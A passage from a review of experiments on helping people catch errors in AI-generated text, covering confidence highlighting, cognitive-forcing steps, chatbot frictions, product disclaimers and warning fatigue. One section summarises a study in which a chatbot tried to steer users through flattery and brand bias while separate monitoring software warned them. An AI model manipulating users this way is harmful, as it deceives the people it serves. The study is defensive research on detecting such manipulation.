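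Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the most elaborate system, U-Lens, for long AI answers. It picks out and ranks doubtful details and doubtful connections between statements. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong, for instance that the answer may have confused two places, and suggests how to check it. Eighteen students and other young adults each worked on two AI-written texts, one with U-Lens and one with a plainer system that labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. They could make five checks per text, using resources such as a Wikipedia page.

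With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct statements, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also took 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. Mei and colleagues did not test a group without marks, so the experiment shows that detailed marks can be better than crude ones, but not that they are better than no marks.

People using U-Lens were also right about a higher share of the statements they checked (72.5% against 62.5%), though the difference could be due to chance. The two percentages are also hard to compare because the statements were different. Nearly all the statements people checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling them all wrong would have scored about 97%. The 72.5% score means people often failed to recognise an error even after the software had led them to it and they had used one of their checks on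 it.

The marks may also have looked more accurate than they were. Mei and colleagues used GPT-5.4 with web search to label the data that trained their confidence estimates. They also used GPT-5.4 to help find the errors in the test material, although a researcher then verified those errors by hand. If the model missed the same kinds of error both times, the test would not have counted them. The sentence labels used the same estimates, so this cannot explain all of U-Lens's advantage.

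### Why the results differ

The quality of the marks is part of the explanation. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to correct the model's overconfidence because they wanted marks like those current products could show. Mei and colleagues trained their estimates on labels from web searches, which tied the marks to outside facts. People cannot gain much from marks that look nearly the same on wrong answers as on right ones, however well they use them.

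What the marks cover also matters. A programmer knows what to do with a highlighted line of code that probably needs editing, but a reader who sees the word "physicist" in red has to work out whether the doubt concerns the profession, the nationality or only the choice of word. U-Lens gives readers a specific possibility to test. That may be why it did better than labels on whole sentences, which participants said marked too much text. The red phrases that Eslick and colleagues put in stories also showed readers where to look but not what might be wrong.

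Marks are of little use to people who cannot check what is marked. A programmer can often run the code, and Mei's participants had a relevant Wikipedia page available. Villavicencio's participants, however, had to answer medical questions that the researchers had chosen because a quick search would not settle them. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the answers right. Marks could have directed such a person to the sentence that needed checking without improving the result.

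The studies also measured different outcomes. People can work faster, with less effort and more trust, and still miss just as many errors. Among the experiments with real estimates of confidence, only Villavicencio and colleagues give full figures for how people treated right and wrong answers with and without marks, and they found no benefit. One experiment on hard medical questions can't settle the matter, but the more encouraging results come mostly from studies that measured other outcomes.

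### When marks cause more errors to slip through

Marks can do harm even when they are fairly accurate, because people may read unmarked text less carefully. One of Mei's participants admitted to doing so, and six of the 18 worried that following the marks had broken up their reading. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let r be the share of errors that the software flags, f the share of flagged errors that readers catch, and u the share of unflagged errors that they catch. Then

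errors caught = r × f + (1 − r) × u

Suppose that readers catch 30% of errors in plain text. The software flags 30% of the errors, and readers catch 60% of those. These numbers are invented, though the 30% for plain text is not far from what Nahar and colleagues found for slight errors. If readers remain as careful as before with the unmarked text, they catch

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39

or 39% of the errors, a clear improvement. If the marks make them relax, so that u falls to 0.10, they catch 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25, or 25%, which is worse than having no marks. The break-even point comes from setting the total equal to the original 0.30:

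u = (0.30 − 0.18) / 0.7 ≈ 0.17

So the marks do harm if readers' catch rate on unmarked errors falls from 30% to below about 17%. The threshold depends heavily on how many errors the software flags:

| Share of errors flagged | Catch rate on unflagged errors below which marks do harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

If software flags only a tenth of the errors, even a small drop in readers' attention to the unflagged text can outweigh the benefit. If it flags at least half of them and readers catch 60% of those, they will catch at least as many errors as they would without it, even if they ignore the unflagged text.

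The experiments give little direct evidence about u. In Kim's experiment, expressing doubt about some answers seems to have made people more careful with the rest, so u may have risen. Marking words in Villavicencio's experiment had the opposite overall effect, which is consistent with a fall in u, but the published averages do not separate flagged errors from unflagged ones. A sentence expressing doubt may remind people that the whole system is fallible, while shading a few words may suggest that the rest is sound. An experiment could test this by planting errors in both marked and unmarked text and comparing the catch rates with those for plain text.

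The calculation also leaves out marks on correct text. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and the software flags three of the wrong claims and 12 of the right ones. Someone who checks every mark will make 15 checks to find three errors. After a few such answers, many people would stop checking, and f would fall. If it fell to 30%, the rate for plain text, the marks would not help readers catch more errors, even if they stayed fully alert to the unmarked text.

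## Experiments with delays and forced checking steps

Marks on an AI answer help only readers who choose to act on them. Designers can remove some of that choice by adding friction, a design element that requires time, effort or a decision before people can use an answer. Researchers call friction cognitive forcing when it makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who are about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. In the best-known test with AI advice, such steps led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but their decisions were no better overall. Later experiments have given weaker or less certain results.

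### What the steps make people do

The simplest step is to make people wait for the answer. A designer can also hide the answer until people click, have them give their own answer first, or ask them to question the one they are given, for instance by saying what it assumes or why it might be wrong.

These steps require different things of people. A wait gives them time but no task, so they may or may not think about the question. A click makes them decide whether to consult the AI at all. People who answer first have to recall what they know before a wrong answer can interfere, and they can then compare their own answer with the advice. For example, someone who must say who built the ark before reading about Moses will probably think of Noah. Questioning the advice is most like the correcting task that worked in the story experiments, because people have to examine the claims in the text.

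### Wrong advice about carbohydrates

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested waiting, clicking and answering first on a task about food. People recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else, a mistake that an attentive person could catch by looking at the photograph.

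The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once, and one of these designs added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the advice, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was supposedly processing the image. Some people also worked without AI.

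| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

People without AI found the right ingredient on about half of the questions that the AI got wrong, so many participants must have known enough to reject the bad advice. When the advice appeared immediately, they found it only 8% of the time. The forcing steps raised this to 27%, reversing a little less than half of the drop caused by the wrong advice.

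Accuracy over all the questions did not improve, and the published averages suggest why. If people who had a forcing step were right 57% of the time overall, and 27% of the time on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the remaining questions was about

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

or 67%. The same calculation gives 72% for people who saw the advice at once. The forcing steps apparently made people pass up some good advice as well, and good advice was three times as common as bad. This is the trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms, in another form.

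On these figures, forcing lowers accuracy by five points when the AI is right and raises it by 19 when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time (5 / 24). That threshold is very rough, because the averages come from separate statistical models and the five-point loss could be due to chance. It also weights all mistakes equally.

### Who disliked the steps and who benefited

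Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On scales from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.91 when the advice appeared at once and 3.72 with a forcing step, and the wish to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62 respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. People did find the forcing designs reliably more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult. They also preferred the forcing designs to working without AI, which scored 3.13.

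The claim that effective checking steps are unpopular rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked a system less did better when its advice was wrong. This could mean that effective steps are unpleasant, or that sceptical people trust AI less and check it more, whatever the design. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably in performance or ratings, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the best one was the least popular.

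The researchers also examined who benefited by splitting participants at the median score on a questionnaire about need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: at once, forced | Low need for cognition: at once, forced |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Both choices right | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |
| Accepted the wrong ingredient | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |

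Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy thinking more than it helped others, and might therefore widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence is clearest for complete answers, where only the group that enjoys thinking more improved reliably. But that group gained nine points and the other gained three, with a standard error of about four points on the difference, which does not prove that the gains differ. The groups also gained almost equally (21 and 17 points) in finding the right ingredient, which is the part of the task where they had to notice the AI's mistake.

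Among people who enjoy thinking, the forced steps reduced trust in the system from 3.89 to 3.56 and the wish to use it from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating fell among the others. So the people who seemed to gain the most from the steps liked them less, perhaps because they felt they would have thought about the advice anyway. But when they saw the advice immediately, they accepted the wrong ingredient on 77% of the questions.

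### When a delay gives people something to do

A delay appeals to designers because it needs no extra question or button. The experiment gives some support for the 30-second wait, but the researchers pooled its results with those of two other designs. They found no reliable difference between waiting, clicking and answering first, but each person tried only two designs, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

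A delay seems more likely to help if people can work on the question before the wrong claim appears. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the wait came before the advice, while people could see the photograph and the list of ingredients. The researchers expected people to form their own answer during the wait and then check the advice against it. In Fazio and Marsh's slowed stories, by contrast, readers had only the text, including its errors, to work with.

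Chatbot users are often less able to make use of a delay than the people looking at photographs. Someone who asks for the date of a treaty because they don't know it can't work it out while they wait. If they ask for a summary of a report they have already read, they could use the time to recall its main points, but the delay doesn't require them to.

Even an effective wait would be expensive when errors are rare. Suppose that waiting works as well as the three forcing designs did on average, raising the share of right answers by 19 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of the questions, each extra right answer of this kind requires

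1 / (0.25 × 0.19) ≈ 21

delayed answers, or about ten and a half minutes of waiting. If the AI is wrong on one question in 20, it takes about 105 delayed answers and 53 minutes. Those figures ignore any good advice that people reject because of the delay.

### A second click before the AI's answer

A designer could avoid some of this downside by adding friction only where people are likely to do better without the AI. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried this with 100 people in the United States. Participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions on four topics, then another 40 for which they could press a button to see the AI's choice.

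In the friction group, people who had scored higher than the AI on a topic had to press a second button each time they wanted its help on that topic. A message beside the button gave their estimated score and the AI's, and asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction. The researchers had deliberately made the AI worse at two of the topics.

| Topic | AI's accuracy | People given the second button, of 53 | Accuracy in the ordinary group | Accuracy in the friction group |
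|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Elementary mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

People in the friction group looked at the AI's answers less often on all four topics, including biology, where nobody had the second button. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned that the AI was weak at mathematics assumed it was weak at biology too, or became more confident in themselves. Participants' later estimates of the AI's score and their own moved only slightly in those directions.

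This spillover discouraged people from using the AI where it was most useful. In biology, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 67%. Their accuracy did not fall when they consulted it less, but the result suggests that adding friction to one kind of answer can change how people treat the others.

Collins and colleagues describe the drop in clicks as a reduction in overreliance, but people can look at an answer without accepting it. Some participants said they clicked to check an answer they already had, or out of curiosity. The experiment recorded only their final answers, so it cannot show how often they adopted a wrong suggestion. Accuracy hardly changed on any topic, and no change was reliable. After each question, participants also learned whether they were right and, if they had looked at the AI's answer, whether the AI was right, so many could have discovered for themselves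 that it was bad at mathematics.

The second button came with a message comparing the participant's accuracy with the AI's, and this message may have caused most of the effect. One participant called it a major factor because it showed that they were twice as likely to be right as the AI. Testing either the button or the scores alone would have separated their effects. The scores were also unreliable, because they came from only five quiz questions per topic. Someone guessing at random among four options would have about a 37% chance of getting at least two of the five right. That would beat the AI's 30%, so they would receive a message saying that they were better than the AI.

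The friction added little time, up to about five seconds per question depending on the topic, and the researchers found no generally reliable increase.

### Questions about what the AI assumed

Asking people why the AI might be wrong seems the most direct step. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say Buçinca's experiment tested this, but none of its designs asked people for such a reason. In their own study, which comes closer, 214 people reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting.

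OpenAI's GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the step assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if participants identified the error or correctly reported that there was none.

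People in one group picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who considered the assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a failed step missed the most. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the control group, which got no question. Ghosh and colleagues say that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but in their main analysis it was reliably better only than the question about a failed step. Even that difference may be less certain than it looks, because the reported statistics imply that the test treated about 285 judgements from 95 people, three from each, as independent.

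A second analysis in the paper's appendix, which accounts for repeated judgements and for differences between people and tasks, ranks the groups in the opposite order. Adjusted accuracy was 33% for people asked about assumptions, 42% for people asked both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for people who imagined a failed step. The paper still describes this as consistent with the main results.

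The most likely explanation is that the appendix reverses the codes for right and wrong answers. The results for task difficulty are also reversed, with tasks that contained errors harder to judge in the main text but easier in the appendix. If the codes are reversed, people asked about assumptions were right 67% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group, which would be a substantial benefit. But the appendix gives two p-values for this comparison, .002 and .33, and correcting for the number of comparisons cannot explain so large a gap. Establishing whether the question about assumptions helped would require checking the data.

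Overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups, but people found the question about assumptions less demanding than both questions together. They still rated the pair as more helpful, although it did not reliably improve their feedback. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the question about assumptions, and one said that imagining a failed step "interrupted my thought process".

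The added questions may also have made some people drop out. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the group asked about assumptions. If the less patient people left, those who stayed would have been more careful than average. But 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both questions, so the burden of the task does not explain the pattern well.

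The errors in this study also differ from semantic illusions, because participants had to find them by comparing the plan with the task and the source document, not by remembering a fact. According to the interviews, both questions sent people back to documents they had neglected. That effect is useful for AI summaries, even if it has not yet reliably helped people catch more errors.

### Where forcing added nothing

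Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found no evidence that writing a reply to a warning made people take it seriously. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. For some participants, separate software monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected such behaviour.

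Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was pushing. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reliably reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other figures. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that requiring a response made the warnings less effective. Briefing people on manipulation beforehand had no reliable effect, with or without a required response.

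Participants could also flag messages that seemed manipulative, but 80% never did. The plain warnings therefore changed people's choices without making them report more of the manipulation. If factual errors work the same way, studies that count only the errors people mark could miss some of a warning's benefit. But the warnings may just have made people warier of the chatbot's recommendations in general. Manipulation also differs from factual error, because a flattering or biased recommendation may contain no false statement for a reader to catch.

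Poonsiriwong and colleagues also summarise a larger experiment, in which 373 participants received AI recommendations while judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who scored low on need for cognition. The task may be part of the reason, because thinking for longer is less useful when people have nothing definite to check. A person who doubts the AI's advice about a meal can look for rice in the photograph, but no single item in a patient's file settles whether the patient will become violent.

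Research on explanations supports this reading. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A forcing step does not by itself make checking easier. If checking a legal citation takes an hour in a library, people who must pause before accepting it will probably still accept it without checking.

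Some designers have tried to make people think by showing only part of an explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. Ghosh and colleagues list such partial explanations among the designs that have reduced overreliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that partial solutions made people rely less on wrong answers than no explanation did, but that complete solutions worked better still. The effort of filling in the gaps apparently did not make up for the missing information. Asking people a question may work better than leaving out part of an explanation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged claims better when the software put its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment or gave none.

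### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

Most of these experiments added one or two steps to a task with a right answer. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six steps in ordinary writing. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one alone and the other six with a chatbot that imposed some kind of friction. After each text, they rated how much the writing felt like their own.

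| Design | What the user had to do | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the answer | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replied | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the answer again every 15 seconds | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Work with replies of one sentence | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get about half as many back | 3.92 |
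| Elenchus | Respond to questions, without getting answers | 4.25 |
| Writing alone | Write everything | 4.71 |

All six designs increased ownership, but they also increased workload and time. People took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word minimum more than doubled this time, and the chatbot that only asked questions nearly doubled it. On average, writing these short texts took longer with every kind of friction than without AI.

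The effects on memory were more selective. Participants did some arithmetic to clear their minds, then tried to reproduce what they had written. Their recall scores averaged 0.38 out of 1 for texts written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for texts written alone. Every design except User Echo improved recall, and the chatbot that asked questions raised it the most, by 0.40. Only that chatbot and the one limited to single sentences reliably helped people recognise their exact wording.

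The weak result for User Echo matters because User Echo is a version of answering first. Chen and Gero suggest that people gave their own view and then received fluent prose they could adopt without much thought. Buçinca's participants could revise a choice between ingredients, where any disagreement with the AI was obvious. In a paragraph of prose, users can miss a false detail beside a point they have just made.

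Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught errors, and they chose topics that required no factual knowledge. Better memory for a text does not show that readers caught its errors, because people can remember the errors too.

The researchers also tried putting random capitals in the chatbot's answers, making the text shake to slow reading, and replacing some nouns with symbols. They dropped these designs before any participants saw them because the answers became too hard to understand and use. This is the closest any of the AI experiments described here comes to testing a hard-to-read font, but the only evidence is the designers' own judgement that the text was unusable. The researchers also rejected long waits because they seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and likely to feel like a punishment.

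### Effort spent on the claim or on the interface

Chen and Gero's interviews show that an added step can easily make people work harder on getting past it rather than on the text. When answers kept disappearing, one participant was busy with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Another complained that holding down the keys took both hands and made it impossible to scroll. When the chatbot required at least 20 words, one person padded the request with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier.

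The table sets the benefit of each main step against its cost.

| Step | Where the effort mostly goes | Effect on errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, clicking or answering first | The question, before the advice appears | Wrong ingredient accepted 48% of the time instead of 64%, no overall gain in accuracy | More complex to use, and 30 seconds per answer for the wait |
| Second click with comparative scores | Deciding whether to consult the AI | Accuracy about the same | A few seconds at most |
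| Naming an assumption | The reasons behind the AI's plan | Fewer errors missed than when imagining a failed step, unclear against no step | No reliable rise in workload |
| Imagining a failed step | The consequences of changing the plan | No reliable gain | No reliable rise in workload |
| Replying in writing to a warning | The warning and the suspect message | No reliable gain over the warning alone | An extra reply each time |
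| Getting questions instead of answers | The user's own argument | Not measured | About three more minutes per short text |
| Holding keys or unlocking text | The interface | Not measured | More time, physical effort and workload |

The case for making people hold down keys or unlock text is the weakest, because these steps make the answer harder to read without giving people any reason to doubt it. They may still suit a designer who only wants people to use a chatbot less. There is a better case for having people answer first if they know something about the subject, and for having them name an assumption if they can inspect the AI's reasoning. A chatbot that only asks questions gives no answers, right or wrong, so it suits a student writing an essay better than someone who needs a fact.

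Readers in the story experiments did better when they had to decide whether particular factual statements were true, and none of these steps requires that. A chatbot could pick out the two or three most important claims in an answer and ask the user to mark each as right, wrong or unchecked before copying the text. This would focus the user's effort on those claims, but the software would have to choose them well, and people could click through without reading.

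Buçinca and colleagues propose another way to limit the burden, which is to force people to think only in the few cases where doing so is likely to improve their decision. Software would then have to predict when the AI is likely to be wrong, so this approach would have the same weaknesses as automatic confidence estimates. People may also come to assume that an answer shown without a pause is safe, much as they may with unmarked text.

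## Evidence from workplaces and everyday use

Most of the experiments with AI answers lasted a single session, and the researchers made errors frequent. At work, people read AI text for months, and most of it is correct. One field experiment comes fairly close to those working conditions. The other evidence comes from the products themselves, research on older kinds of warning, surveys and court records.

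### The MIT and Accenture trial

In *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, Gosline, Zhang and colleagues from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture report a test of coloured marks with Accenture's own business research staff. Four of the seven authors worked for Accenture, which had also developed the tool. One of the four, Chakraborty (2024), puts the number of participants at 140 in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*.

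Participants had 70 hours to turn ChatGPT's text into two executive summaries of company profiles. They could consult any source and use as much of the text as they liked. One group saw plain text. A second group saw likely errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of points from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A third group saw the same, with purple marking wording that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources.

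People without marks missed 31% more errors than people with marks in the first summary and 10% more in the second. They noticed 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for people who saw orange and blue marks and 48% for people who also saw purple ones. The purple marks don't seem to have been worth the extra time. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer than people without marks on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, while orange and blue marks alone added no statistically significant time.

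The 31% is hard to interpret because the MIT Sloan Management Review article gives only the comparison, not the rates behind it. The marks might have cut misses from 52% to 40%, or from 13% to 10%. The article also doesn't report how often people deleted a sound statement because it was orange. The blue list named the missing points, but people still failed to deal with about half of them. Some may have thought the points were not worth including.

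The lighter marks could also have slowed people down more than the result suggests. Each group had about 47 people. If completion times had a standard deviation of 60% of the average (an invented figure), only a difference of about 24% or more would have been statistically significant. The marks could then have added ten minutes to every hour of work without the researchers detecting it.

Two features of the design limit how far the trial's results apply to real products. The researchers produced the marks using both software and human judgement, so fully automatic marks could be less accurate. They also deliberately left some planted errors unmarked. The number of these that people caught would show whether marks make readers less careful with the rest of the text, but the article does not report it, and no fuller paper seems to have appeared. It is also unclear whether the overall figures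 for missed errors include the unmarked ones.

The final summaries shared 60% to 80% of their content with ChatGPT's text, according to an automatic similarity measure, so an error that people missed had a good chance of reaching the finished document. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in AI tools or their willingness to use them.

People whose errors were marked were also no more likely to say they had become aware of the types of errors to look for. Gosline and colleagues take this as a sign that users may overestimate their ability to find errors. A simpler reading is that these people accurately reported not having learned to find errors themselves, since the errors were already marked for them.

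Gosline's later remarks are more favourable than the results. In the UNSW BusinessThink interview *In praise of friction*, she says that adding friction improved accuracy "without meaningfully increasing task time". If she means this trial, her claim holds at best for the lighter marks.

Accenture also uses friction in its own AI projects. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that project owners must answer four questions about risk before they start, and that risky projects get extra oversight. Accenture executives speak well of this procedure, but Stackpole gives no figures on whether it catches errors.

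### What chatbots show their users

The main chatbots show general reminders and source links but leave users to check the answers. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, shows individual users an on-screen reminder that it can make mistakes, and lists links below answers that draw on the web (Microsoft, 2026).

On 31 October 2025, Microsoft told administrators that Copilot Chat, its version for organisations, would by default no longer show the reminder that AI can make mistakes, because some users found it too distracting and others found it too subtle (Microsoft, 2025). Three days later, Microsoft decided to keep the reminder visible and let administrators make it bold and add a link to their own AI policy. Microsoft would not say how many testers had asked for its removal, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot drops AI can make mistakes alert by default* (2025).

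For a while at least, Google offered more than a reminder. In March 2026, its help page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a button that searched the web for content related to the statements in an answer. It coloured a statement green if the search found similar content, and orange if the search found differing content or nothing relevant. Statements without a colour either made no factual claim or could not be evaluated from the available information.

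These colours had the advantage of depending on outside sources instead of the model's own confidence. But orange could mean either a contradiction or a lack of evidence, so readers had to click on the statement to find out which. The button was also inside a menu below the answer, so people had to suspect an error before they would use it.

By October 2026, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* described only the source links. Google has probably withdrawn the button, although it may just have stopped documenting it. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google still tells users to double-check Gemini's responses about people.

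Other companies give similar advice. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells users to verify quotes and data, visit links directly and remember that a confident answer can be wrong. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises users not to rely on Claude as their only source.

A link is useful only if someone opens it, and its presence may reassure people who don't. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand or misquote the sources it provides, and tells families to read them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented, though trust typically fell once people checked them.

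### Disclaimers in medical answers

A chatbot can also put a warning in the answer itself and tailor it to the subject. Newer models do this much less often with medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 questions that patients commonly search for, and asked each question three times. They also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said that it was not a medical professional or could not replace one; advice to see a doctor did not count.

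| Year of the models | Medical answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The first row covers only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 figure comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them in 2.5%. The decline is therefore less regular than the yearly averages suggest, but all four models in the 2025 figure had low rates (0%, 0%, 1.8% and 2.1%).

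The study's corresponding claim about images conflicts with its detailed results. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report that one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging those with the near-zero rates of the other three models gives about 10%. On these figures, disclaimers on images fell by about half.

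The researchers tested all the models in early 2025, so the study compares generations of models, not what patients saw in each year. They also queried the models through programming interfaces, which leave out any notice that a chatbot's website shows below its answers. A patient could therefore have seen a general warning below an answer that the study counts as having no warning.

Sharma and colleagues argue that disclaimers should return to every medical answer and adapt to the severity of the case, but they did not test whether disclaimers help patients notice mistakes. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a general notice helped people catch only a few more errors, so people would probably miss only a few more without one. A disclaimer could still help by prompting people to see a doctor.

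### Warnings that people stop noticing

Habituation is the fading of a response to a warning that people see repeatedly. Someone who reads 30 chatbot answers a day, 250 days a year, sees the same notice 7,500 times a year. Nahar's participants saw their notice for about 15 minutes. The best evidence on longer exposure comes from outside AI.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings about dangerous sites and faulty security certificates. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the certificate warnings, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. For malware and phishing warnings, the rates were only about a tenth in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome. Frequent warnings can therefore still work, but how well they work depends a good deal on their design.

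Those figures are averages, so they do not show whether people's responses faded. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded the permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings changed in appearance. In a related experiment with brain scans and eye-tracking, attention to repeated warnings fell during each day and partly recovered overnight. A chatbot could likewise vary its notice or show it less often, although readers could not tell from a change of colour which answer is wrong.

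Drug alerts are closer to AI marks because each one concerns a particular decision. Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, doses and interactions between drugs. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because the software often warns about combinations that a doctor has chosen deliberately. But doctors who get used to dismissing needless alerts may also dismiss important ones.

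In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) investigated the cause of this fatigue. Clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also reduced acceptance. But the response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. If people respond similarly to marks in AI answers, the number of needless marks in each answer may matter more than how long a person has used the tool.

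In her interview with UNSW BusinessThink, Gosline also says that people quickly get used to friction and that organisations should keep changing it. Research on browser and phone warnings makes this plausible, but her trial at Accenture covered only two summaries, too few to test this.

### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, much like an airport baggage check. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

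Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists read the same mammograms under two conditions. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when half the images in a session showed cancer, and 30% when the images were mixed into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

In a follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) attributed the effect to a change in response bias and not in sensitivity. People demand stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see, which can be sensible. Consider a reader who tells wrong statements from right ones with sensitivity d' and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. If a share p of the statements is wrong, this reader achieves

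errors caught = Φ(d'/2 − k)

false alarms = Φ(−d'/2 − k)

with k = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

where Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. With a d' of 2, the results are as follows:

| Share of statements that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reader is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row, but catches far fewer errors when they are rare. The experiments with images suggest that real people adjust less than this. The equal weighting also does not suit prescriptions or contracts.

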